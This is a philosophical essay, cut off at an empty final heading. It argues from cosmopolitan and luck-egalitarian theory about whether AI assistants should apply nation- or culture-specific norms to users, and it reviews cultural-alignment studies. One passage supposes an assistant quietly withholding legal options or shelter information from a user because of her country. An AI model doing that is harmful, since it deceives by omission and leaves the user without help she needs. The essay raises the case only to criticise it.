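# Moral arbitrariness of nationality and culture as an argument against group-specific AI norms

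## What is at issue when an AI assistant follows the norms of a nation or culture?

Nobody chooses the country or culture they are born into. Cosmopolitan philosophers such as Thomas Pogge, Simon Caney and Martha Nussbaum have argued, mainly about wealth, rights and borders, that this accident of birth should not determine what a person is owed. The same reasoning may apply to AI assistants, which people now ask for advice about work, health and family. If it does, then perhaps an assistant should not answer people according to the norms of the nation or culture they seem to come from.

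### Group-specific norms and their sources

A group-specific AI norm is a rule or default that makes an AI assistant behave differently because of the nation or culture it takes its user to belong to. The assistant usually has to infer this, sometimes wrongly, from the language of the question, a location, an account setting or a remark such as "I am from India". The definition does not cover differences that come from the culture a question is about. A Brazilian and a Korean who ask how to behave in a Finnish sauna both need to hear about Finnish saunas, whatever their own cultures. A person-centred universal standard, by contrast, is a standard of AI conduct owed to every user as a person, regardless of nation or culture. Two people can still get different answers under such a standard, for instance because one of them has mentioned that she is religious.

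Group-specific norms can come from different parties. A state can pass laws that forbid or require certain content for users inside its borders, and a developer can adapt its product to a region. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, built around local curricula and teaching methods, as well as a wider aim of AI that uses local languages, respects local laws and reflects local norms and values. Law and regional adaptation can overlap. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, a planned ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates would have content restrictions fitted to Emirati law and social values.

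The remaining source is a research method that trains a model to match a population's survey answers. Most of this work uses the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has put standard questions about religion, family, gender and politics to representative samples in more than 90 countries. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses survey questions and people's answers to train a separate adapter for each of ten cultural settings (Iraq and Jordan together stand for Arab culture, Argentina and Mexico for Spanish). An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. When someone specifies a target culture, the system switches on the matching adapter. An alternative that needs no training is to instruct the model that it is a chatbot from a certain country and understands that country's cultural context.

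This kind of work usually measures success by how close the model's distribution of answers is to the population's. A common measure is the normalised Wasserstein distance. It counts what share of the answers would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other, then divides by the largest possible distance, which is N − 1 steps for a question with N options. Suppose half of a population picks option 1 and half picks option 2 on a four-point question, while the model always picks option 1. Half of the model's answers must move one step, so the distance is 0.5, and dividing by 3 gives about 0.17. A model that always gives the most popular answer therefore scores badly where people are divided.

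Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, applied a normalised distance of this sort to 63 personas from the United States, Poland and China, each defined by country, sex, age group and education. They then trained each model on the five personas it matched worst. This took fewer than 1,200 training examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and it cut the mismatch of the Polish model Bielik by 16.8 percent. However, Bielik's worst-matched personas, which had all been American before the training, were elderly Chinese afterwards. Adilazuarda and colleagues found a different problem when they tested their adapters on judging which texts are offensive in each culture. For each culture, they divided the score of that culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter reached, then averaged the results. An average of 1.0 would mean that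 every adapter did best on its own culture's texts, but one version of the Llama model scored 0.76 when trained on survey data alone. Training a model on a nation's survey answers is therefore easy, but it does not reliably make the model behave like that nation.

A survey of people's values is also not enough to establish a norm for an AI assistant, because the respondents described their own values and were not asked how an assistant should advise others in their nation or culture. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a research framework that generates cultural norms to guide a model's advice, warns against treating a common practice as an obligation. It recommends presenting such norms as contextual expectations that users can contest or decline.

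Researchers who favour group-specific norms argue mainly that an assistant without them is not neutral. Language models learn mostly from English text, and the people who rate their answers during training have come disproportionately from rich Western societies. Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise an earlier evaluation by Tao and colleagues in which five GPT models expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later versions which nationality to answer for improved the match with local values for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but did not remove the Western default. On this view, a single worldwide standard is in practice one group's standard applied to everyone. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, deny that there is any one moral canon for a globally deployed AI, and argue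 that attempts to universalise one ethical tradition tend to entrench the norms that already prevail. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that a widely used system that assumes a single doctrine reproduces "cultural hegemony". Adilazuarda and colleagues add that a Western slant makes a model less useful to much of its audience.

This research aim is called cultural alignment. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) accepts the concern behind it but objects that the usual schemes use nationality, ethnicity or language as a proxy for culture, and so reduce something fluid to a set of static stereotypes.

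### Moral arbitrariness and moral cosmopolitanism

A decision is ordinarily called arbitrary when nothing relevant supports it, as when a teacher grades essays by the first letter of the pupil's surname. Similarly, a feature of a person is called morally arbitrary when it is the wrong kind of thing to settle how that person fares or what others owe them. Birthplace is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* describes how affluent people often conclude that only luck separates them from poor people in poor countries, that they did nothing to deserve their better start, and that the inequality is therefore unjust. "Arbitrary" can mean here either that nobody chose the feature or that the feature gives no reason for different treatment, and it is easy to confuse the two.

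Luck egalitarianism is the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no responsible choice of their own. Its defenders usually want to correct for brute luck, such as a meteorite hitting one's house, but not for the results of deliberate gambles, such as losses on the stock exchange (Brouwer and Kloeg, *Luck egalitarianism*, 2025).

Moral cosmopolitanism is a claim about who counts. It holds that individual persons are the ultimate units of moral concern, equally, and for everyone. The usual statement of it is Pogge's, which Caney (2005), in *Justice Beyond Borders*, quotes in full and adopts. It has three elements:

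- Individualism. The ultimate units of concern are human beings. Families, tribes, cultural or religious communities, nations and states matter "only indirectly, in virtue of their individual members or citizens".
- Universality. Every living human being has this status equally, and not just some subset such as men, aristocrats or the members of one religion.
- Generality. The status has global force, so each person is an ultimate unit of concern for everyone, including people who share neither a country nor a faith with them.

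Universality concerns who has the status, while generality concerns who must respect it. Someone who believes that all human beings have equal worth, but that only each person's compatriots need care about it, accepts universality and rejects generality.

The three elements are compatible with many moral and political views. Caney points out that utilitarians, who want to maximise everyone's welfare, and rights theorists, who do not, can both accept them, and that some religious thinkers have combined the equal standing of all persons with illiberal politics. He also distinguishes the moral doctrine from institutional cosmopolitanism, which calls for global political institutions, and cultural cosmopolitanism, which holds that a person does well to draw on many traditions. A moral cosmopolitan may reject a world state or live entirely within one tradition. Cosmopolitans also disagree about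 partiality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), strict cosmopolitans give no extra weight to compatriots when they consider the duty to provide aid, while moderate ones recognise that duty across borders but also accept special duties to compatriots.

### Two women and an arranged marriage

Two twenty-year-old women live in different countries, and each woman's parents have arranged a marriage for her. Both women ask the same AI assistant, in equivalent words, whether they may refuse. Most people in the first woman's country think a daughter is bound by her parents' wish, while most people in the second woman's country think she is not. The assistant can tell which country each woman is from, but it has no information about what she believes, whether she likes the man, or what would happen to her if she refused.

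Real assistants have been tested on a similar case. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, to three assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on behalf of users from ten countries. On marriage, the assistants mostly favoured the user's own choice. Their advice on the arranged marriage was about 1.8 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than the study's survey benchmark for the users' countries. That figure deserves little weight because the benchmark was a survey question about divorce, not arranged marriage, and other language models did the scoring. But the direction of the difference fits the complaint about Western defaults.

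The answers to the two women could differ in four ways.

1. Local law and services. The assistant might describe different marriage laws and name different courts, helplines or shelters. What matters for this purpose is where each woman lives. A foreigner living in the first country needs to know that country's law as much as a citizen does.

2. Tone and forms of address. One answer might use a formal pronoun, speak of the parents with more deference and suggest an indirect way of raising the subject, while the other is blunt. OpenAI's published rules expressly allow regional versions to vary in language and tone.

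3. The moral verdict. The assistant might tell the second woman that the decision is hers, and tell the first that a daughter ought to accept her parents' choice. Country cues can push models in this direction. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave six language models everyday scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicted with a personal preference, and had them choose between the two. The country in the scenario shifted the choices by 7.8 percent, against 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. The models allowed the preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and followed the norm more often in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Borah and colleagues call it over-culturalizing when a model enforces a generalised norm and ignores individual variation, and over-personalizing when it treats a stated preference as sufficient and overlooks the local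 context.

4. Information withheld. The assistant might leave out, for the first woman only, that the law lets her refuse or that a shelter would take her in. This can happen without any false statement and without any moral verdict, and she may never find out. OpenAI promises that in its own consumer products such as ChatGPT it will tell users, in each response, what type of information it has removed for legal reasons and why, though it will not disclose the content. Under that rule the first woman would learn that something was missing, but perhaps not that there was a shelter.

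An assistant can vary in one of these respects and hold the others fixed. OpenAI distinguishes tone from facts, and says that localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Whether a daughter ought to obey her parents is not obviously a question of fact, so that wording by itself does not clearly settle whether localization may change the assistant's verdict.

### Three conclusions the argument might support

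Someone who thinks nationality and culture morally arbitrary could draw any of three conclusions about the assistant, in rising order of strength.

The equal-service claim is that no user should get a worse assistant because of nationality or culture. Under this claim, both women should get equally accurate legal information, equally careful reasoning and equal attention to the risks they run. Their answers can differ as long as neither woman gets worse service.

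The common-floor claim is that some protections are owed to every user, whatever the norms of the user's group. A defender might hold, for instance, that the assistant must never hide from either woman that she can get help, but may follow local custom in everything above that minimum, such as how to break the news to her parents. Which protections belong on the floor needs further argument. *Positive Alignment* suggests starting from values that recur across many cultures, including bodily and psychological safety and the ability to exercise agency. It acknowledges that some political and cultural traditions rank such values below collective stability or institutional authority.

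The uniformity claim is that an assistant should apply the same norms to every user, with no group-specific norms. If the assistant tells the second woman that the choice of a husband is hers, it must judge the first woman's case by the same norm, and it may not tell her that her parents' wish binds her merely because most people around her think so. The two answers can still differ, because a single rule, such as stating the marriage law where the user lives, would direct the two women to different courts.

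## Why do luck egalitarians say birthplace should not decide how well people fare?

The argument about birthplace grew out of an earlier argument about social class and talent. The American philosopher John Rawls made that earlier argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which he discussed how the citizens of a single country should share its wealth and opportunities. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge extended it to people born in different countries. Simon Caney then gave a version that applies whether or not those countries have anything to do with each other.

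### Rawls on talent and social class

Rawls asked what makes a society's basic structure just, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions taken together, such as the constitution, markets, property and the family. These institutions give people unequal prospects from birth. A lawyer's child and a cleaner's child start life with different opportunities, and neither did anything to deserve the difference.

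Rawls led up to his own view by criticising simpler ones. In the system he called natural liberty, the law lets anyone apply for any position and a free market settles incomes. Family wealth and past accidents then strongly affect who gets what, although he considered them "arbitrary from a moral point of view". One remedy is fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their parents' class. But even if this worked perfectly, talented people would still earn more than others, and they do not deserve their talents any more than they deserve the parents they were born to. Rawls added that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a fortunate upbringing. He concluded that anyone who objects to the influence of class on income should also object to the influence of talent.

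Rawls denied that society should cancel out all differences in talent. He held that the natural distribution of talents is "neither just nor unjust", and that the same is true of people's starting positions at birth. These are natural facts, and only the way institutions deal with them can be just or unjust. A caste society is unjust because its rules make birth the condition for entering a privileged class.

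Rawls's own proposal combined fair equality of opportunity with the difference principle, which allows inequalities of income and authority only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off group. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can give them incomes of 10 and 10, 30 and 15, or 60 and 12. The difference principle selects 30 and 15 because the poorer group gets the most that way, even though 60 and 12 has the larger total. The principle lets talented people keep their higher pay only because it benefits the poorer group.

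Rawls was not quite a luck egalitarian, because his difference principle lets some people remain worse off through bad luck when every alternative would be worse for the poorest group. He also discussed a principle closer to luck egalitarianism, that undeserved inequalities should be redressed, but he treated it as one consideration to weigh against others.

Rawls presented his remarks about luck as preparation for his official argument, which is about which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Luck egalitarians instead treat the remarks as a premise in their own right. Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, describes the global argument as an extension of what its defenders take to be Rawls's central argument.

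### Why Rawls stopped at the border

Rawls limited his principles to a single society, which he assumed for the time being to be "a closed system isolated from other societies". He hoped that other problems of justice would become easier once he had solved the problem of justice within one society. He warned that the same principles might not suit private associations, informal customs or relations between states.

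When he turned briefly to relations between states, he imagined a second agreement among national representatives who do not know how powerful their own nations are. He thought they would choose familiar rules of international law, including the equality of peoples, self-determination, self-defence, the keeping of treaties and limits on the conduct of war. These rules protect weak countries from attack, but none of them limits how much richer one nation may be than another, so they do not help people who have the bad luck to be born in a poor country.

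Many readers thought this inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, they charged that Rawls ignored the arbitrariness of belonging to one state and not another, and that he should have condemned the gap between rich and poor across borders as well as within them. His own text gave the charge some support, since he had listed sex, race and culture among the fixed characteristics that become starting places in life when a society attaches unequal basic rights to them. The encyclopedia's *International Justice* notes that citizenship seems as arbitrary as race or gender, and cites the political theorist Joseph Carens, who compared citizenship in a rich country to feudal privilege.

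The charge succeeds only if borders make no difference to the reasons for equality, and Rawls came to believe that they do make a difference. When he published a fuller account of international justice two decades later, Pogge pointed out in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* that it still contained no egalitarian principle of distribution.

### Beitz on natural resources and trade

Beitz gave the first detailed version of the global argument in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He first argued that even if countries were self-sufficient, Rawls had overlooked natural resources, which some countries have in abundance and others lack.

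Beitz argued that the location of natural resources is a purer case of moral arbitrariness than the distribution of talents. One can defend a pianist's claim to her talent without saying that she deserves it, because the talent is already hers and developing it is part of how she becomes who she is. A diamond deposit, by contrast, lies in the ground until somebody takes it, and when some people take scarce resources, others have to go without. If representatives of nations did not know what resources their own countries had, he argued, they would agree to share resources, or the benefits from them, so that every society had a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs.

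A person's culture helps make her who she is, so by Beitz's test it looks more like a talent than a diamond deposit. His argument about resources therefore does not automatically apply to culture, even though people choose neither their culture nor the minerals under their country.

Beitz accepted that self-sufficient countries would not be bound by a global difference principle. If people produce nothing together, there is no joint product to divide. But he denied that actual countries are self-sufficient. Companies move capital to where labour is cheaper or markets are better, and they sell their goods in a world market. Beitz thought trade and investment produced large gains overall, though he found it harder to say how people shared them. If cooperation inside a country makes its members' shares a matter of justice, cooperation between countries should support a similar principle for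 the world.

This changes what the difference principle requires. Suppose the poorest group in one country has an income of 20, the poorest group in another has 2, and neither country can do more for its own poorest group by itself. Each country, taken separately, satisfies the difference principle. Applied globally, the principle would require different rules of trade or ownership if they could raise the poorer group's income, even at some cost to the people who have 20.

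### Pogge on nationality and shared institutions

In Part III of *Realizing Rawls* (1989), Pogge described nationality as a "deep contingency", like genetic endowment, race, gender and social class. Each can become the basis of institutional inequalities that a person faces from birth and cannot escape. A person can sometimes change nationality, but only if another state agrees.

Laid out in order, the extended argument has five steps:

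1. Nobody chooses or deserves the country of their birth.
2. Shared global institutions, such as the rules on trade, borders and the ownership of resources, give people better or worse prospects depending on that country.
3. People uphold these institutions and could change them.
4. Institutions that turn an undeserved accident into a lasting disadvantage are unjust unless the people who do worst under them could reasonably accept the inequality.
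5. Present global inequalities do not meet that condition, so they are unjust.

Without shared institutions, birthplace would remain a natural fact in Rawls's sense, perhaps unfortunate but not unjust. Beitz's example of an institution that makes birthplace a matter of justice is a 1962 United Nations resolution declaring that nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. The resolution turns the accident of living above a mineral deposit into a legal claim to exclude everyone else. Beitz considered it unjust on its face but saw mitigating factors, since its purpose was to protect developing countries from exploitation by foreign companies.

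Critics deny that trade and treaties are enough. According to Tan, several philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake, hold that questions of distributive equality arise only among people who live under the same coercive legal authority. On this view, a state owes its citizens terms that even the poorest could reasonably accept because it forces its laws on them. No world authority does this, so they think people in different countries have a duty to relieve severe poverty but no duty to limit inequality as such. Tan replies that people also owe foreigners a justification for any global order they help to impose on them. This is plausible, but it does not show that only an egalitarian order could be justified to foreigners. Rawls thought that rich peoples had met the demands of reciprocity once they had fulfilled a duty of assistance and every people had an acceptable, working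 government. The choice between these views depends on how far the global economy resembles a state, and the fact that birthplace is a matter of luck does not settle that.

Focusing on institutions also allows Pogge to limit what he asks of individuals. Steinhoff notes in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'* that Pogge calls it "a non-starter" to demand that each person show equal concern for everyone else. Parents may favour their own children, and a passer-by may give money to one beggar and not another. Pogge requires impartiality only when people design or run shared institutions, much as a referee has to be impartial during a match but not at home.

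Steinhoff objects that people may also be partial when designing institutions. He imagines a mother voting on three international schemes for children's health care. Two would save slightly more children overall, but only the third would save her own child. Steinhoff argues that if she may rescue her own child from drowning instead of two strangers, she may also vote for the third scheme. His example makes a good case for allowing some partiality of this kind. But it relies on the bond between a mother and a child whose life is at stake, so a voter who prefers a scheme merely because it favours her compatriots would need another argument.

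Beitz and Pogge both later defended global reform on less demanding grounds. In *Against Global Egalitarianism*, Miller (2005) notes that Beitz came to emphasise the harmful effects of global inequality more than the claim that it is wrong in itself, while Pogge based his case on the duty not to violate human rights. As far as Miller knows, neither has explicitly given up the egalitarian principle.

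### Caney's global equality of opportunity

In "Cosmopolitan Justice and Equalizing Opportunities" (2001), Caney starts from the belief, which many people hold about their own society, that nobody should have worse opportunities because of class or ethnicity. He argues that if this is because class and ethnic origin are the wrong kind of thing to determine a person's opportunities, then nationality seems to be the wrong kind of thing too. A person born into a poor nation has done no more to bring about her situation than a person born into a poor family.

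This is a scope argument, which tries to show that the reasons for a principle within one society also apply to people outside it. In his later book, Caney asks whether the domestic and global realms differ "in a morally relevant way". Someone who accepts equal opportunity at home but rejects it abroad therefore has to identify such a difference, and pointing out that foreigners live across a border only restates the distinction that needs defending.

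In *Cosmopolitan Justice* (2002), Darrel Moellendorf wrote that under global equality of opportunity, a child from the Mozambican countryside would have the same statistical chance of a top job at a Swiss bank as the child of someone who already holds one. The example combines two kinds of luck, because the children differ in class as well as nationality. A farm labourer's child in Switzerland is presumably also less likely than the banker's child to run a bank. To isolate nationality, we would have to compare children from the same class in the two countries.

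Taken literally, the example also sets a demanding standard. Miller points out that a Swiss bank will prefer candidates who speak German, French or Italian, and that some offices are open only to members of a particular society. He suggests reading the principle as requiring equivalent opportunities rather than identical ones. The Mozambican child would then need the same chance of an executive post at some bank, perhaps in Mozambique, with the same pay and benefits.

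Caney's formulation allows for this. He was answering Bernard Boxill, who argued in 1987 that cultures have different ideas of success, so no single list of desirable jobs would suit them all. Caney's principle therefore does not require access to the same jobs. As Miller quotes it, the principle is that equally able and motivated people should have the same chance of reaching the same number of posts, with "a commensurate standard of living". Miller, who rejects global equality of opportunity, finds this both too narrow and too vague.

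Caney's principle differs most clearly from Pogge's argument when there are no shared institutions. Suppose two islands have never had any contact. One has fertile land, good schools and many well-paid jobs, while the other is so barren that even its most able children can expect only a bare living. The richer islanders then discover the poorer island and could easily help improve opportunities there. On Pogge's institutional account, the inequality is not yet an injustice because no common rules produced it, though the richer islanders may have a humanitarian duty to help. Caney can already call it unjust because the children on the barren island have worse opportunities merely because of where they were born, and the lack of common institutions may even be a reason to create some.

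This version avoids the dispute about whether the global economy is enough like a state. It also avoids the institutional account's odd implication that richer islanders could escape the demands of equality by refusing to trade. But it means Caney can no longer appeal to people's responsibility for the rules they impose on others. He has to hold that simply being a person gives someone a claim to equal opportunities against strangers who played no part in worsening her situation. People who think justice governs only relationships will reject that premise, and the analogy with class and ethnicity may not persuade them, since the familiar cases of both kinds of disadvantage occur within a single society.

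### What people should have fair shares of

| Version | What it distributes | Whom it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Rights, opportunities, income and wealth | Members of one society |
| Beitz, for self-sufficient countries | Natural resources or the benefits from them | Societies, for the sake of their members |
| Beitz and Pogge, for an interdependent world | Mainly income and wealth | Everyone under shared global institutions |
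| Caney and Moellendorf | Opportunities to reach well-rewarded positions | People everywhere with similar ability and motivation |
| Luck egalitarianism in general | Advantage, however a particular theory measures it | All people |

Rawls measured how well people fare by their primary social goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which he assumed rational people want whatever their other aims. He did not measure how satisfied people were with their lives. A monk and a stockbroker want different things, and Rawls did not think that in a theory of justice we need to rank their ideas of a good life to judge whether each has a fair share of the means to pursue them.

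People with equal opportunities can still have unequal incomes. If two equally gifted women in different countries could both have become engineers, but one chose to fish for a living, Caney's principle does not count the difference in their earnings as an injustice. His principle also permits some inequalities that result from luck. A man with few marketable talents may have poor prospects in every country, but he has no complaint against the gifted under this principle, because it compares only people of similar ability. A thoroughgoing luck egalitarian would object, since the man did not choose his talents any more than his nationality.

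Advantage is the broadest of these measures. Depending on the theory, it might include health, happiness or what a person is able to do, as well as income and jobs. It can capture disadvantages that a comparison of salaries would miss, but it is harder to apply across cultures that value different things. Whichever measure they use, luck egalitarians object that birthplace leaves some people with less than others.

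## Why do Kantian cosmopolitans hold that every person is owed the same standards?

Cosmopolitans who follow the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argue from a person's standing, meaning the treatment she can demand simply because she is a person. Their argument applies even where nobody has less of anything. Suppose the immigrants in a town earn as much as the natives, live as long and are just as happy, but have to step off the pavement whenever a native walks by. A luck egalitarian who measures advantage by income, health or happiness will find nothing to correct, but the rule is still objectionable because it ranks immigrants below natives.

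### Dignity and the kingdom of ends

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant contrasted price with dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it, as a new coat can replace a worn one, and dignity if it has no equivalent. Kant held that persons have dignity because they are rational agents. They can set goals for themselves, ask whether they have good reasons for what they want to do, and obey a moral law because they see that it is right.

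This is why he thought no local fact, such as nationality, wealth or reputation, could raise or lower a person's dignity, though such facts may affect how useful someone is to others. Dignity does not depend on how well someone uses their reason either. A daughter who accepts her parents' choice of husband without question has the same capacity to judge it as one who refuses, so they have the same dignity. An obvious difficulty is that newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities lack this capacity, or do not have it yet, and most people think they have equal standing too.

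Kant asks us never to treat humanity merely as a means, but always also as an end. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. The lender cannot agree to the deception because he does not know about it, so the borrower is using him merely as a means. The same objection would apply to an adviser who hid a woman's legal options from her so that she would do what her parents wanted.

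Kant called the community of all such persons the kingdom of ends. Each member helps to make its laws and must obey them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared rational beings to the citizens of a republic because they are free, equal and independent, though the laws they share are those of morality. He imagined this community by setting aside its members' personal differences and the content of their private goals, so a law that made sense only to people of one nation could not belong to it.

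We can set these differences aside when choosing a law and still consider them when applying it. If the law is to help other people pursue their goals, a musician and a farmer will need different help. Equal dignity therefore rules out ranking people by nationality but does not require treating everyone identically.

Kant did not always follow his own principle. He defended European colonialism until the mid-1790s, and he never gave up the view that women are inferior to men in morally relevant respects. Some critics count such lapses against cosmopolitanism. The encyclopedia replies that they come from too little cosmopolitanism, since the idea of world citizenship gives us a reason to condemn them. That is a fair defence of the principle, but Kant's example also shows how easily people can mistake their own group's prejudices for conclusions they have reached by reason.

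### One moral community without one government

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a voluntary league of states to keep the peace, rather than a single government for this moral community. Each state should adopt a republican constitution and respect the rights of foreigners as well as citizens. The league would have no army to force its members to obey, because that would violate their sovereignty. Kant also feared that laws lose force as a government extends over a larger area, so a world monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

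Kant's contemporary Anacharsis Cloots disagreed, arguing that if individuals need a common authority to be safe from each other, then the whole world needs one too. He called for the abolition of all existing states. Many critics have since thought Kant inconsistent for not going further. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld reads Kant more favourably, interpreting the loose league as a first step towards a federation with real powers, which peoples must join by their own decision.

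Kant held that individuals have some rights that do not come from their own state. He added a third kind of public law, cosmopolitan law, to constitutional and international law. Under it, people have rights as "citizens of the earth", including hospitality, the right of a stranger who arrives in another country not to be treated as an enemy. Kant thus thought that everyone has the same moral standing but that separate states should make and enforce most of the law. Similarly, someone can think that every user of an AI assistant has the same claims without wanting one world authority to write the assistant's rules.

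### Nussbaum on the accident of birth

In February 1994 the philosopher Richard Rorty urged the American left, in a *New York Times* article, to value national pride and a shared national identity. Nussbaum (1994) replied in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* that a person's first allegiance should be to the community of all human beings.

Nussbaum draws on the Cynic philosopher Diogenes, who called himself a citizen of the world, and on the Stoics, the Greek and Roman school that developed his idea. She writes that the place of one's birth is just an accident, and that "any human being might have been born in any nation." The Stoics concluded that differences of nationality, class, ethnicity or even gender should not become barriers between people. Nussbaum adds that people deserve respect for their reason and moral capacity, which they have wherever they are born. She calls the Stoic world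 citizen the source of Kant's kingdom of ends.

The Stoics did not ask people to give up their local ties. Hierocles, a Stoic of the first or second century, pictured each person at the centre of concentric circles. The smallest contains the self and the next the immediate family, followed by more distant relatives, neighbours, fellow citizens and finally all of humanity. He urged people to draw the circles towards the centre, so that they come to treat strangers more like neighbours. Nussbaum says people may keep their ethnic and religious identifications and even regard them as part of who they are.

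Nussbaum's best-known phrase, "morally irrelevant characteristic", comes from her discussion of Rabindranath Tagore's novel *The Home and the World*, in which an Indian landlord, Nikhil, is willing to serve his country but refuses to worship it. She writes that someone who says "I am an Indian first, a citizen of the world second" defines himself by such a characteristic. She thinks nothing then stops him from putting his religion before his country and his caste before his religion. She objects to putting nationality first, but she does not claim that nationality should never affect how we treat someone, and the rest of her essay would make little sense if she did.

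Nussbaum proposed that schools teach children about the rest of the world and encourage them to see themselves as world citizens. She thought this would help countries solve shared problems such as pollution, and would make Americans face their obligations to the rest of the world, where people could not all live as Americans do without causing ecological disaster. She also thought it would teach Americans about themselves, since a student who learns how other societies raise children discovers that a household with a working father and a mother at home is one arrangement among many, not the natural one. Cosmopolitans therefore have their own reason to worry about an AI assistant with Western defaults, which may present a local custom as common sense.

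Her fourth argument for cosmopolitan education bears most directly on group-specific norms. Rorty wanted Americans to join hands across race, class and religion. Nussbaum asked why the values that unite them should lose their force at the border. Her reasoning has roughly this form:

1. Citizens ought to respect one another across differences of race, class, religion and gender.
2. They ought to do so because of basic features that people have as human beings.
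3. People in other countries have the same features.
4. So citizens ought to respect people in other countries too.

Her example is people from China, whom Americans are supposed to regard as fellows once they live in the United States, but not while they live in China. She cannot see how a border could make that difference. She adds that anyone who lets one morally arbitrary boundary limit respect has no principled way to tell fellow citizens to ignore other such boundaries.

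The argument depends on the likeness claimed in its second premise. A patriot could reply that Americans should unite because they live under the same laws, pay for each other's schools and have to make decisions together, while people in China do not share those ties with them. This is a good explanation of why someone may owe taxes or jury service only to her own country, but a poor one of why she should not despise a Chinese neighbour, since he deserved the same respect before he arrived. The argument therefore succeeds for basic respect, but not for every duty that citizens have to each other.

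### Special care for one's own

Nussbaum accepted that people may give extra care to those close to them. Most parents do far more for their own children than for anyone else's, though they do not really think their own children matter more. She argued that this is good for children in general, because childcare would go badly if every adult felt equally responsible for every child. She thought the same was true of politics, and that special care is best justified "in universalist terms".

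Justifying partiality by its good results also limits it. If parents may favour their own children because children do well that way, then somebody has to look after children who have no parents. Likewise, if countries may put their own citizens first because people do well that way, then those countries have to explain what happens to stateless people and to those whose governments cannot protect them.

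Charles Beitz, replying to Nussbaum in the Boston Review, stated the principle more precisely. He wrote that differences between people can count in practice, but treating them as significant requires a justification that is reasonable from a point of view that gives equal concern to everyone's interests. He thought some forms of patriotism pass this test, because people need political institutions to flourish, these are mostly states for now, and states cannot work without some loyalty from their citizens.

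On Beitz's version, a cosmopolitan has to ask whether the defenders of a group-specific AI norm can justify it to the people it affects, including users who belong to the group but do not share its customs. She does not have to reject the norm outright.

### What Nussbaum later withdrew

Nussbaum's position changed. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism* (2007), she separated cosmopolitanism, an ethical view about how people should organise their loyalties, from the political principles she had developed elsewhere. Under those principles, every person is entitled, because of her equal dignity, to a threshold level of ten capabilities, such as living in good health and being safe from violence. The principles leave open how to treat inequalities above the threshold. Nussbaum wanted Catholics, Jews and secular people to be able to accept the list for their own reasons, so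 she insisted that her theory "is not and could not be a form of cosmopolitanism". Such a theory supports something like the common-floor claim about AI assistants but has little bearing on the uniformity claim.

A year later, in *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism* (2008), she rejected two claims she had tentatively endorsed earlier. One was that duties to humanity always take precedence over other duties. The other was that particular obligations, such as those to a family or a country, are only local ways of fulfilling universal ones.

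She gave two reasons for the change. Rawls's later work had persuaded her that political principles should be acceptable to reasonable citizens with many different outlooks, many of whom value particular attachments for their own sake. Reading the Roman emperor and Stoic Marcus Aurelius had also convinced her that life without such attachments would be empty for most of us. She now recommends that we first accept some strong duties to humanity, and then ask how far we may devote ourselves to the people and places we love. On this view, a mother can care for her son because he is her son, without first showing that the world goes better when mothers care for their sons.

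Nussbaum later defended patriotism itself. Liberal democratic nation states, she argued, are good for all human beings because they give people a voice in the laws that govern their lives. Such states remain stable only if citizens feel attached to them, and attachments to a family, city or ethnic group are not enough. States need even more of this loyalty to ask for sacrifices, such as paying for foreign aid or redistributing wealth at home. They therefore have good reason to encourage it, with songs and stories as well as principles. Nussbaum knew this was risky. The American Pledge of Allegiance began in the 1890s as an attempt to promote equality, but by the 1940s schools were expelling the children of Jehovah's Witnesses for refusing to recite it.

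In *The Cosmopolitan Tradition* (2019), Nussbaum criticised the Stoic idea of dignity that she had praised in 1994. According to von Eschenbach's (2019) review of the book, she traces the mistake to the belief that the dignity of our moral capacity is complete in itself. If nothing external can damage a person's dignity, then poverty cannot damage it, and duties to give material help seem optional compared with duties of respect. Nussbaum objects that the Stoics could not then explain why slavery or abuse is an affront to dignity either. She argues that people need food, education and care to develop the capacities for which we respect them.

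Kant's view in its simplest form has this problem too. Kant can say that a starving woman has the same dignity as anyone else, but he needs a further argument to show that others must feed her. Similarly, an AI assistant might address two users with equal respect but give only one of them the information she needs.

Nussbaum still considers birthplace an accident. In *Ethics of Cosmopolitanism* (2019), she repeats that any child might have been born in any nation and spoken any language, though she also calls local attachments valuable in themselves and finds the word "cosmopolitanism" too vague to be useful. In *Nussbaum, cosmopolitanism and contemporary political problems*, Burns (2013) argues that she is still a weak cosmopolitan, despite her denials. She still believes that all persons have equal dignity and strong claims on everyone else, but no longer that loyalty to humanity must come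 first.

### Caney's argument for universal principles

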